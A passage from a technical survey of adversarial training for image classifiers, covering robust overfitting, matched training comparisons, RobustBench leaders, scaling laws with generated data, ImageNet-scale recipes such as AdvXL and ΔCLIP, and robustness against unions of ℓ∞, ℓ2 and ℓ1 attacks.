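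For most of those improvements, the group compared its baseline with published figures instead of retraining the rival method. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack tests give some independent support. In those tests, the early-stopped network from Rice's group had 53.42% accuracy, and no CIFAR-10 model trained without extra data did better at that limit. But the network was twice as wide as those used for TRADES and the original baseline, so width may explain part of its lead.

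Other remedies for overfitting did not replace early stopping. The group tried two penalties on large parameters and two ways of altering training images, masking out a patch (cutout) and blending pairs (mixup). By the end of training, the best of these had 51.2% robust accuracy on the 18-layer network, 2 points less than early stopping alone. When the group cut the learning rate more smoothly, robust accuracy still declined and the best epoch was worse. Only extra data gave a clear improvement. With 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best epoch reached 59.8% robust accuracy.

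Two curriculum methods, dynamic and friendly adversarial training, beat a standard baseline on a wide network. That baseline probably came from a 200-epoch run without early stopping, while the curriculum runs lasted 120 epochs. Robust overfitting alone can lower robust accuracy by 8.2 points on this dataset, so the two methods' reported leads may come partly from less overfitting.

### The same settings for every method

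Developers also differ in training choices other than early stopping. Pang and colleagues compared the settings of 21 published methods for CIFAR-10 and found that they varied widely, even for the same architecture. For example, weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at each update, was 0.0001 in dynamic training, 0.0002 in friendly training and the original standard baseline, and 0.0005 in the curriculum of Cai's group.

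To measure the effects, they trained an 18-layer network with a fixed recipe and changed one setting at a time. The recipe trains on PGD-10 for 110 epochs, cuts the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105, and keeps the model from the epoch with the best PGD-10 accuracy. It gave 82.52% clean accuracy, 53.58% under PGD-10 and 48.51% under AutoAttack.

The next table compares their results with the effect of early stopping and the gains reported for curricula on a wide network. All changes are in percentage points of robust accuracy.

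| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Last epochs instead of the best one | −8.2 (PGD-10) |
| Slightly different weight decay | a loss of more than 7 |
| Batch of 512 instead of 128, wide network, same learning rate | −6.4 (PGD-10) |
| Adam optimiser instead of gradient descent with momentum | −4.5 (AutoAttack) |
| Label smoothing, best of four strengths | +0.7 (AutoAttack) |
| Learning rate raised gradually at the start | −0.4 to −0.1 (AutoAttack) |
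| Perturbation limit raised gradually at the start | −0.3 to 0.0 (AutoAttack) |
| *Reported gain:* Cai's curriculum, as rerun | +0.3 (PGD-20), −4.5 (Carlini–Wagner) |
| *Reported gain:* dynamic training | +2.9 (PGD-20), +0.5 (Carlini–Wagner) |
| *Reported gain:* friendly training, limit of 16/255 | +4.1 (PGD-20), +1.9 (Carlini–Wagner) |

Four routine choices can each change robust accuracy by more than any of the curricula reportedly did. A curriculum's gain may still be real, but a comparison that doesn't control for these choices can't show that it is. The best evidence for dynamic training is still the 2.4-point gain in its developers' matched experiment on a small network.

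Unequal training settings can hide a real gain as well as create a false one. Rice and colleagues trained their early-stopped PGD network with a weight decay of 0.0005, whereas TRADES had used 0.0002. According to Pang and colleagues, the differences between the two setups can change robust accuracy by about 5 points. When they retrained TRADES with their own recipe, it achieved the best AutoAttack result at the time. The claim that early stopping cancels the advantage of TRADES therefore rests partly on an unequal comparison.

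Weight decay also improves robustness in ways beyond limiting overfitting. Networks trained with low weight decay learned faster and overfitted more, but the higher value still gave better robustness when the learning rate was cut before overfitting began.

### Curricula under the common recipe

Two of the experiments with this recipe test curricula directly. In the first, the perturbation limit rose linearly from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. Clean accuracy rose by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy under AutoAttack was unchanged or slightly lower. This agrees with the later *Ignition Phase* experiments, in which 20 initial epochs of ordinary training left AutoAttack accuracy unchanged. Weak attacks early in training seem to do no harm, so a developer can use them to save computation. Raising only the perturbation limit doesn't save any, however, because each attack still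 takes ten steps. The experiment covers only short curricula, whereas the curriculum from Cai's group increases the number of attack steps throughout training.

The second experiment tested friendly training, which stops each attack soon after the first error. Pang's group allowed one more extra step at each of two chosen epochs and tried three pairs of epochs:

| Epochs at which an extra step was added | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
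|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

Under PGD-10, friendly training seems to gain 3 or 4 points of clean accuracy and lose less than one point of robustness. Under AutoAttack, the loss is 2 to 2.6 points, most of which PGD-10 misses. The schedule thus trades robustness for clean accuracy more than it improves both. This is the most direct independent evidence on any of the three curricula, but it applies only to a training limit of 8/255. The developers got their best robustness at 16/255, which Pang's group did not test.

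A later experiment suggests which images account for the lost robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and identified the images that it classified correctly but got wrong under an attack of one tenth the usual strength. Weakening or removing the training attack on these images hardly changed the final robustness, and a suitably weakened attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on images farther from the decision boundary clearly reduced robustness. Friendly training weakens the attack on both groups because it stops each attack near the first error. A curriculum that weakened the attack only on the first group might keep the gain in clean accuracy while losing less robustness. Wang and colleagues build their own method on this idea, so their experiment is not an independent re-test.

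Matched training lets researchers attribute a difference to a method, which a stronger attack does not. But one recipe may suit some methods better than others, and Pang's group chose theirs for standard PGD training. They also warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets. Tuning every method separately with the same budget would be fairer but would take far more computation.

### The leaders in 2026 and their clean accuracy

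As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was from Bartoldson's group. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, the second figure being about 30 points higher than the original standard network's. The top CIFAR-100 model has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% under AutoAttack. Both are very large networks trained with tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images, and neither model's ranking is due to a curriculum or an ensemble.

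MeanSparse, a 2024 method that ranks second on each list, adds a step to an already trained network to make its internal signals sparser. Its results show why testers still need adaptive attacks as well as AutoAttack. Adding MeanSparse to the CIFAR-10 leader seemed to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But the added step can hide the gradient, so testers used a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients and kept the real step for predictions. Accuracy fell to 73.10%, lower than without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, the same test turned an apparent gain of 2.1 points into a loss of 0.4.

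MixedNUTS, which ranks third on the CIFAR-100 list, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and needs no further training. It is the closest to an ensemble defence among the leading models, and it mainly improves clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much clean accuracy each of 186 robust models loses. On CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel limit, MixedNUTS came closest to the best ordinary model, at 4.3 points below it.

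Most papers on robustness report the clean accuracy of the robust model but not that of an ordinary model. To address this, Bunzel compared each model from RobustBench with published figures for an ordinary network of the same architecture, or of a similar one where no figure existed. The table gives the average results.

| Dataset and limit | Models | Clean | AutoAttack | Clean accuracy lost, all matches | Lost, exact matches only |
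|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The average drop on CIFAR-10 is close to the 7.9-point drop for the Mądry group's wide network in 2017. The CIFAR-100 figure is less certain because only 10 of the 38 models have an exact match.

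The best recent models lose less accuracy, but the size of the loss depends on the reference model. The CIFAR-10 leader is 5.8 points below the best ordinary model of any architecture, but only about 1.7 points below the ordinary network that Bunzel uses as a stand-in for a similar large one. The second comparison favours the leader, which had 300 million synthetic images to learn from. Bunzel does not retrain any models, so his figures mix the effect of adversarial training with differences in data and training settings. His robustness ranking puts MeanSparse first because it uses the AutoAttack figures rather than the best known ones.

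In tests by Pang's group, friendly training recovered 3 or 4 points of clean accuracy but lost about 2 points of robustness. Since the average loss of clean accuracy is nearly 8 points, the gain is worthwhile if a developer can accept the lower robustness. Newer variants have had no comparable independent test. According to Bunzel, the most recent model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so none of the curricula, ensembles or fast methods proposed since then has an entry.

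## Scaling studies: model size, data and compute

The CIFAR-10 model that led RobustBench in April 2026 is a very large network trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. Scaling studies measure how much larger models, more data and more compute each improve robustness. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, fit a formula to the results, and use it to predict the robustness of models they have not trained. Such a study could also show whether a curriculum that gains a point or two on a small network gains as much on a large one.

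### What a scaling law fits and how it can fail

The simplest formula is a power law, in which the error equals a constant times compute raised to a negative power. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the error by the same proportion, and the results lie on a straight line when plotted on logarithmic axes.

Results from a narrow range of compute rarely show how far a trend continues. Suppose one formula predicts the percentage error at compute C as 40C^(−0.05) and another predicts it as 20 + 20C^(−0.11), and that experiments cover only C from 1 to 100. Over that range, both predictions fall from 40% to about 32% and never differ by more than 0.3 points, a gap that ordinary variation between training runs would hide. At a C of one million, the first formula predicts 20.0% and the second 24.4%. With more compute, the first continues towards zero, while the second never falls below 20%.

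Extrapolation also assumes that the rest of the training recipe stays the same. If the larger models in a sample were also trained on more data, a fit on size alone mixes the effect of the extra data into the effect of size.

### Millions of generated images

For years CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were the main limit on robust accuracy, as one would expect if robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, removed much of that limit by generating up to 50 million labelled images with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into images. The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so no outside photographs were used.

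An epoch still contained 50,000 images, of which 70% or 80% were generated, so adding generated data did not make an epoch longer. The best results, however, took many more epochs. Training used the TRADES loss and weight averaging. The table shows how the gain grew on two wide networks, WRN-28-10 and the larger WRN-70-16. Some rows also differ in batch size.

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
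|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | None | 400 (best epoch) | 84.55% | 54.37% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first million images raised robust accuracy by 9 points and clean accuracy by more than 6, with the same network and number of epochs. No curriculum or ensemble has produced a gain of that size under AutoAttack in a controlled comparison. The previous best WRN-70-16 trained without outside photographs reached 66.11% robust accuracy, using 100 million images from an older diffusion model.

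Image quality mattered as well as quantity. It is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. With one million images, robust accuracy rose from 57.78% at an FID of 35.5 to 62.81% at 2.5 and 63.35% at 1.8. An earlier group got the same 63.35% on the same model, WRN-28-10, with 100 million images at an FID of about 3.3.

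Adding generated images almost eliminated robust overfitting. Without them, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 9.1 points between the best epoch and the last. The drop shrank to 5.4 points with 100,000 generated images and 0.8 with 200,000, and disappeared with 500,000. At that point early stopping, which had matched most of the improvements published before 2020, made no difference. Longer training began to help instead. With 20 million images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%.

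Dynamic and friendly training may have led on a wide network partly because they reduced overfitting, and with plentiful data there is no overfitting to reduce. Nobody appears to have rerun either method with generated images, but results for other small-dataset techniques suggest that the advantage might shrink. Wang and colleagues tried five ways of altering training images more heavily, including one designed for adversarial training, and none beat plain cropping and flipping once the training data included a million generated images.

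Advice on batch size also changed when generated data was added. In experiments without extra data, Pang's group found that a batch size of 512 performed worse than 128. With 5 million generated images, raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.90% to 65.50%.

Wang and colleagues report that gains flattened after about 500,000 images and attribute this to the network's limited capacity. The length of training is a simpler contributing cause. Each run lasted 400 epochs of 50,000 images, 70% of them generated, so it drew 14 million generated images in total. That is enough to use a pool of 500,000 about 28 times over, but most of a pool of 50 million is never used. The plateau at the upper end therefore reflects the length of training and provides little evidence about the value of more data.

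### A formula for size, data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to these effects. They trained eight wide networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. Apart from rare repeats, each network saw each image once, so the fit measures the value of a new image. They completed more than 230 runs, all using TRADES with ten-step attacks.

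Their first approach takes the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute and fits a power law through those points. It has no term for image quality and no lower limit on the loss. The second approach adds both:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the data grow. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images of the given quality. L is the TRADES loss on test images. The fitted constants are

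$$A=6.69,\quad \alpha=0.24,\quad \beta=0.23$$

$$B'=9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28},\quad E'=0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

Worse images raise the floor E′ and lower B′, the part of the loss that more data can remove.

The third form uses a more complicated data term, where poor image quality stops extra images from helping. It was the only form that also fitted the results for the worst generator. The researchers fitted the second and third forms without the small networks trained on very large, high-quality datasets, because those networks had higher losses than the formulas predicted. Including them changed the second form's constants only slightly.

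The floor accounts for most of the predicted loss of the best current network, which has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples, both beyond the range of the fit. With an FID of 1.65, the second formula gives a loss of 0.695, made up of 0.059 for network size, 0.075 for data and 0.561 for the floor. Bartoldson's group convert loss L to accuracy with a straight line, roughly 1.26 − 0.75L, which gives 73.7%. The measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%, but the formula predicts accuracy under a PGD attack, which usually leaves about one point more than AutoAttack does. The forecast was therefore about one point too low, which is still a good result for a modest extrapolation.

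More than four fifths of the predicted loss would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited data of this quality, which would limit robust accuracy to about 84%. Perfect images, with an FID of zero, would raise that limit to about 90%.

### Dividing the compute

Compute is proportional to N × D, and this recipe uses about 7,822 operations per parameter per image, compared with 6 per parameter per token in the usual rule for language models. The number is large because a convolutional network applies each parameter at many positions in the image, and because each update needs the equivalent of 27 forward passes.

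For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when

$$N^*\propto C^{0.48},\qquad D^*\propto C^{0.52}$$

A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use a network about 3.0 times as large and about 3.3 times as many images. This balance changes when the images are poor. With the worst generator, the first approach gives exponents of 0.73 for network size and 0.27 for data, so most of the extra compute should go into the network.

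By this rule, the 2023 record network was too large for its training data. Bartoldson's group tested this by training a network of 79 million parameters with the same compute as the 267-million-parameter record network. The smaller network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 70.69% for the larger one, and needs less than a third of the computation for each prediction. Halving a network from its optimal size raises the training compute by only about 10%, so a smaller network trained for longer suits a developer who expects to make many predictions.

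### The predicted ceiling and what people see

The accuracy ceiling near 90% depends on the formula. With perfect images, the loss floor is 0.48 in the second form and 0.52 in the third, or about 90% and 87% accuracy. The disagreement is larger for the first approach, which predicts a loss of 0.50 for one generator at 10²⁵ operations, about 7,000 times the compute of the best network. The second form puts the floor for the same images at 0.56, which would make 0.50 impossible at any scale. Both fit the existing runs. Converting loss to accuracy adds more uncertainty, because nobody has trained a network with a loss near the predicted floor.

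Bartoldson and colleagues therefore investigated why a ceiling should exist. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of those images. Assuming people would correctly label every image that the network did, their average accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%.

The group judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. On 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong answer. For instance, the attack had given an object the visible features of a bird or a deer. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

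The match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling is suggestive but weaker than it looks. Because the attack targeted the network, the experiment measures how often such an attack also stops a person from recognising the original content, rather than human robustness. The sample was also very small, consisting of three colleagues who know the dataset. The conclusion that a limit of 8/255 on images of 32 by 32 pixels sometimes permits a real change of content is better supported, and no classifier should therefore be expected to score 100% on such a test.

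Reaching human-level robustness by scale alone would take an estimated 10³⁰ or so operations, even with perfect images. That is roughly 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 graphics processors of the kind current in 2024.

### What a few more points cost

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked the same question with a different experiment. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks and varied the size (from 36 million to 266 million parameters), the loss (standard or TRADES), the activation function, the number of attack steps (1, 2, 5, 7 or 10) and the length of training. Some runs added one million generated images. They then took the best run at each level of compute and fitted

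$$\text{accuracy}=50.86\times C^{0.01}$$

For a model with 60% accuracy under AutoAttack to reach 63%, C^0.01 must grow by a factor of 63/60, or 1.05. Compute must therefore grow by a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, which is slightly more than the whole range of compute in the experiment.

The figure is rough because the published exponent has only one significant digit. A true value of 0.015 would make the factor about 26, and 0.005 would make it about 17,000. The fit also explains only 76% of the variation. At any of these values, accuracy still rises very slowly with compute, and the group conclude that compute alone will not solve the problem.

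Bartoldson's second formula gives a much smaller increase in compute for the same step. Going from 60% to 63% takes only about three times the compute if network and data grow together in the best proportion. The difference is probably due mainly to the data. Debenedetti's group trained its networks on at most a million generated images, so additional compute went into larger networks, more attack steps and more repetition of the same images. The two results are compatible because extra compute helps little when the data stay fixed, and considerably more when new images are added.

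Even then, on Bartoldson's constants, moving from 73.7% to 77% takes about 30 times the compute, and reaching 80% takes about 5,000 times. The two studies share an author, Bhavya Kailkhura, and both use wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, so their agreement about slow growth is not fully independent evidence.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested which choices predicted accuracy. The use of generated data, the loss function and network size were the best predictors, ahead of the number of attack steps. Without generated data, results depended heavily on the loss function and weight averaging. Adding generated data made those two choices matter less and network size matter more.

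Their attempt to reproduce an earlier result shows how uncertain such comparisons are. They followed a published recipe for a model with 63.58% accuracy and carefully checked the code and settings, but got 59.92%. This 3.7-point shortfall is larger than the step in the worked example, so an unnoticed detail of the setup could reduce accuracy by more than their fit predicts a hundredfold increase in compute would add.

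### From 53 machines to billions of images

Adversarial training was applied to ImageNet later because it needed so much compute. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first PGD training on ImageNet, which ran on 53 machines, including three backups. Progress remained slow for some time. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) claimed a record accuracy of 38.61% under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 4/255, as is usual for ImageNet. To save time, its networks were trained for only ten epochs with five-step attacks.

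Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, raised the record by 11.4 points with a recipe called AdvXL. Their largest network, ViT-g, reached 71.0% robust accuracy and 83.9% clean accuracy. It is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of square patches. Most of the training images came from DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.4 billion web images.

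AdvXL keeps the cost down by training mostly on very small images. Wang and colleagues list three stages for ViT-g, whose patches are 14 pixels wide, with two attack steps at first and three later:

| Stage | Images seen | Width in pixels | Patches per image | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.12 billion | 84 | 36 | 2 |
| 2 | 38.4 million | 224 | 256 | 3 |
| 3 | 6.4 million | 336 | 576 | 3 |

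The computation in such a network is roughly proportional to the number of patches. Multiplying patches by passes for each stage puts the whole schedule at about a twentieth of the computation needed to train on every image at 336 pixels with three-step attacks. Nearly all of this saving comes from the small images, since using three attack steps in the first stage as well would raise the total by only about 30%.

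*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with AdvXL, applied a similar schedule to CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Training began on 112-pixel images with PGD-2, moved to 224 pixels with PGD-3, and finished at 336 pixels with PGD-4. The caption side had already been trained on clean data and stayed fixed. The resulting model, ΔCLIP, classifies ImageNet pictures by comparing them with the class names, without training on ImageNet's labels. Its accuracy was 74.8% on clean images and 60.0% under attack at 4/255.

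Two earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE, added a short stage of adversarial training on ImageNet to an ordinary CLIP model. Their most robust versions reached 42.5% and 35.4% accuracy under the same attack. Both lost much more clean accuracy than ΔCLIP on several other image datasets, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting on ImageNet.

### Whether the staged recipes are a curriculum

ΔCLIP's schedule is a curriculum by the usual definition, because the attacks go from two steps to four. Raising the resolution also strengthens the attacks. If the small image is made by averaging blocks of pixels in the large one, an attacker can reproduce any permitted change to the small image by shifting every pixel in the matching block by the same amount. The large image also allows fine patterns that averaging would erase, so the attacker has strictly more options at high resolution.

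A schedule from weak attacks to strong ones has worked with billions of images and a very brief final stage. In AdvXL, more than 99% of the images went through the network at the lowest resolution. This is much better evidence that weak early attacks do no harm than the experiments with small networks on CIFAR-10 could provide.

The results for AdvXL and ΔCLIP don't show whether the order of the stages improves robustness, because both also differ from earlier ImageNet models in network size, data, training length and resolution. Isolating the effect of the schedule would require training the same network on the same images with the same total compute, but with attacks of constant strength. We have found no such comparison for either recipe. The increase from two attack steps to four is also much smaller than the increase from zero to seven in the curriculum of Cai's group.

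The comparison with TeCoA and FARE is evidence against one extreme schedule: nearly all ordinary training, with a brief adversarial stage at the end. On CIFAR-10, robustness also fell when ordinary training took up at least half of the epochs. But ΔCLIP was a larger network and had far more data for its adversarial stages, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the schedule.

A further experiment by the ΔCLIP group suggests that the success of adversarial training depends on the initial image encoder. The group attached image encoders to a language model and trained the combination to answer questions about adversarially altered pictures. This training added robustness when the encoder was ΔCLIP but failed completely with an ordinary CLIP encoder.

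Generated data may also behave differently at this scale. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* that earlier attempts to use such data on ImageNet brought limited improvements. In their own experiments, the loss oscillated during training and overfitting followed, so although overfitting nearly disappeared on CIFAR-10, it may persist at this scale unless the training recipe changes.

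### Why larger ordinary models can look more robust

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 existing image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. It measured attack success, the share of images that a model classified correctly at first but got wrong after they were altered. Attack success fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but by only 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images.

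Larger models were usually trained on more data (correlation 0.59). When the researchers fitted size and data together, the effect of size was 12.5 points and the effect of data was 0.5 points.

The alterations came from six groups: random changes of colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the picture, objects pasted onto new backgrounds, corruptions such as noise and blur, and artistic versions of the same objects. All were fixed or random, and none used a model's gradients or were adversarial examples transferred from a substitute model. The study therefore measures average accuracy on difficult pictures rather than the worst case for each picture.

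The two can give opposite results. The 36 models included OpenAI's original CLIP networks, which classify unusual pictures fairly well. In the tests of ΔCLIP, a high-resolution version of one of these networks had 76.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 0% under attack at 4/255. Zimmerli and colleagues say future work should check whether their trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

Their fitted line also cannot hold indefinitely, because it reaches zero attack success at about 35 billion parameters and becomes negative beyond that. Even within the measured range, individual models lie far from it. For the largest DINOv2 model, with 1.14 billion parameters, the line predicts about 20% attack success, but the measured figure was 10.3%. The researchers attribute DINOv2's good results to carefully selected training data.

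### What the curves imply for the variants

No published scaling law found so far compares a curriculum, ensemble or distributionally robust method with standard adversarial training across a range of model sizes. The existing laws describe PGD and TRADES training, but they can still show what a variant would have to achieve.

A variant that only saves compute would add little robustness at the frontier. On Bartoldson's constants, doubling the compute of the best current network would add about 0.8 points of robustness. A curriculum that halved training compute and changed nothing else would therefore add 0.8 points if the developer used the saved compute for a larger run. By the same calculation, the time N-FGSM saved over PGD with weight averaging in Pan and Yao's benchmark would add about 1.4 points, less than the 2.7 points it lost. LIET would have a small net gain, since it lost only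 half a point and the time it saved would add about 1.1. These estimates assume that gaps measured on an 18-layer network stay the same on one with 366 million parameters, which nobody has checked.

A variant that lowered the error floor would be much more valuable, because more compute cannot lower it. Its advantage over standard adversarial training would persist or grow as networks and datasets get larger. *Generalist++* (2025), which merges the weights of copies trained for different goals, comes closer than most variants to testing this, but it was tested on only two ImageNet networks, which is too few to show a trend. On the smaller network, ResNet-50, it made small gains of 1.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.9 points under AutoAttack over standard adversarial training with three-step attacks.

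Among the ensemble results, the one from Grefenstette's group on joint training is the most interesting to extend. They trained two networks as one, and the pair beat a single network of roughly the same total size by 5 points. If even half of that advantage held with large networks and generated data, it would exceed the gain from a tenfold increase in compute for the best current model. However, their experiment tested only one size, used only the original 50,000 images, and predated AutoAttack.

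Robust-optimisation objectives, by contrast, appear to help less when more training data is available. Bai's group found that their distributional fine-tuning helped less on networks that had already trained with generated images. Debenedetti's group found that the choice between the standard loss and TRADES mattered less once generated images were available. Neither experiment measured the effect across a full range of dataset sizes, but in both, extra data provided some of the benefit that had come from the objective.

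## Tests on unfamiliar attacks and shifted data

Most scaling studies test a network against the kind of attack used in its training, but real attackers can choose another kind. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter trained an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network against changes of up to 0.03 per colour value, or about 8/255. Its accuracy was 50.7% against those attacks but 16.0% against attacks with an ℓ1 limit of 12.

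The ℓ1 distance adds up the sizes of all the changes. An ℓ1 limit and a per-pixel limit each allow attacks that the other forbids. With colour values running from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 limit of 12 lets an attacker change 12 values from one extreme to the other, enough to recolour four pixels completely. The per-pixel limit forbids that but allows a slight change to all 3,072 values, which can add up to an ℓ1 distance of 92.

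### Accuracy against a union of attacks

Union accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every attack in a set. It describes an attacker who can pick whichever attack works on each image. Separate results for each attack don't determine it. Suppose a model has 60% accuracy against each of three attacks, so each attack fools it on 40 images out of 100. If all three fool it on the same 40 images, union accuracy is 60%. If they fool it on different images as far as possible, the 120 failures can cover all 100 images, and union accuracy is zero. In general, with accuracies a₁ to aₙ,

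$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_{i}(1-a_i)\Big)\;\le\; A_{\text{union}}\;\le\;\min_i a_i$$

In practice, failures overlap a good deal. The best CIFAR-10 network from Maini's group had 48.0%, 64.3% and 53.0% accuracy under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and its union accuracy was 47.0%, one point below the maximum those figures allow. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, saw a similar overlap and suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack. The Maini network's three accuracies average 55.1%, so a developer who reported only the average would overstate its security by about 8 points.

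### Why one kind of robustness can exclude another

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, on some data, no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. In a simplified version of their example, the label is +1 or −1 and the first input value equals the label. Another 10,000 values each average 0.02 times the label, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier can use the first value or add up the others. The sum averages 200 times the label, with a standard deviation of about 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

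An ℓ∞ attacker who can change each value by 0.04 barely affects the first value but can shift the sum by 400, from 200 to −200. An attacker with an ℓ1 limit of 2 can move the sum by only 2 but can turn the first value from +1 to −1. Using both the first value and the sum doesn't help, because an input whose first value is +1 and whose other values are negative on average could be a positive example after the ℓ∞ attack or a negative one after the ℓ1 attack. Any answer is wrong in one of these cases, so the average error across the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than guessing.

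The theorem shows that a feature is robust only with respect to a particular attack. Tramèr and Boneh do not claim that it applies to photographs, which are much more complicated.

### Training against several attacks at once

There are two obvious ways to extend the min-max objective to several kinds of alteration. Let Δₚ be the set of alterations that limit p allows, and n the number of limits. A developer can average the worst losses,

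$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{p}\max_{\delta\in\Delta_p}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

or train only on the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{p}\max_{\delta\in\Delta_p}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Minimising the maximum loss is ordinary robust optimisation with a larger set of permitted alterations. Minimising the average can leave one loss high, because losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.2 have the same average as three losses of 0.8, even though their maximum is almost three times as large.

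Maini's group proposed a third method, multi steepest descent (MSD), which combines the attacks within each step. The algorithm computes one gradient and tries three moves from the current alteration, one suited to each limit. It pulls each result back inside the corresponding limit, keeps the one with the highest loss and continues from there. The attack can therefore switch between kinds of change from step to step, whereas separate attacks search independently.

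The table gives their CIFAR-10 results on 1,000 test images, with limits of 0.03 (ℓ∞), 0.5 (ℓ2) and 12 (ℓ1).

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 attacks only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Worst of three | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average of three | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
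| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Training on the worst attack did worse here than averaging, although it should favour union accuracy. On MNIST it did better than averaging, with 42.1% against 34.9%, while MSD reached 58.4%. Tramèr and Boneh also found it slightly better, with 61.1% against 59.4%, in a CIFAR-10 experiment with two attacks and smaller limits. The choice of objective seems to matter less than how well the algorithm solves it. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiment, networks trained against a single attack reached 71.0% (ℓ∞) and 66.2% (ℓ1) against that attack. The lower figure is the most that could be expected from one network against both, so combining the two defences lost about 5 points.

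Training against more attacks takes proportionally more computation. With three attacks of ten steps each, the averaging method takes 30 attack passes and three training passes, for a total of 33, compared with 11 for a single attack. The worst-attack method takes 31. MSD shares one gradient among its three moves but must run the network forward on each result. If an attack pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, an MSD step takes about five forward passes, compared with six for three separate attacks and two for one. Tuning adds more computation. In the MNIST search by Maini's group, only 10% of the worst-attack runs exceeded 40% union accuracy, while about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%.

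### How training can hide a weakness

Gradient masking caused many of the failed MNIST runs. Tramèr and Boneh traced it to first-layer filters that ignore any pixel value below about 0.3, the ℓ∞ limit. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so an ℓ∞ attacker cannot raise them far enough to have any effect. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can raise a few pixels well past 0.3, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow toward those changes.

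A network trained on all three attacks with PGD can reach a low training loss without resisting ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Attacks that use no gradients revealed this by reducing union accuracy to about 50%. Single-step training can weaken its own attack in much the same way, but this network was trained with strong multi-step attacks.

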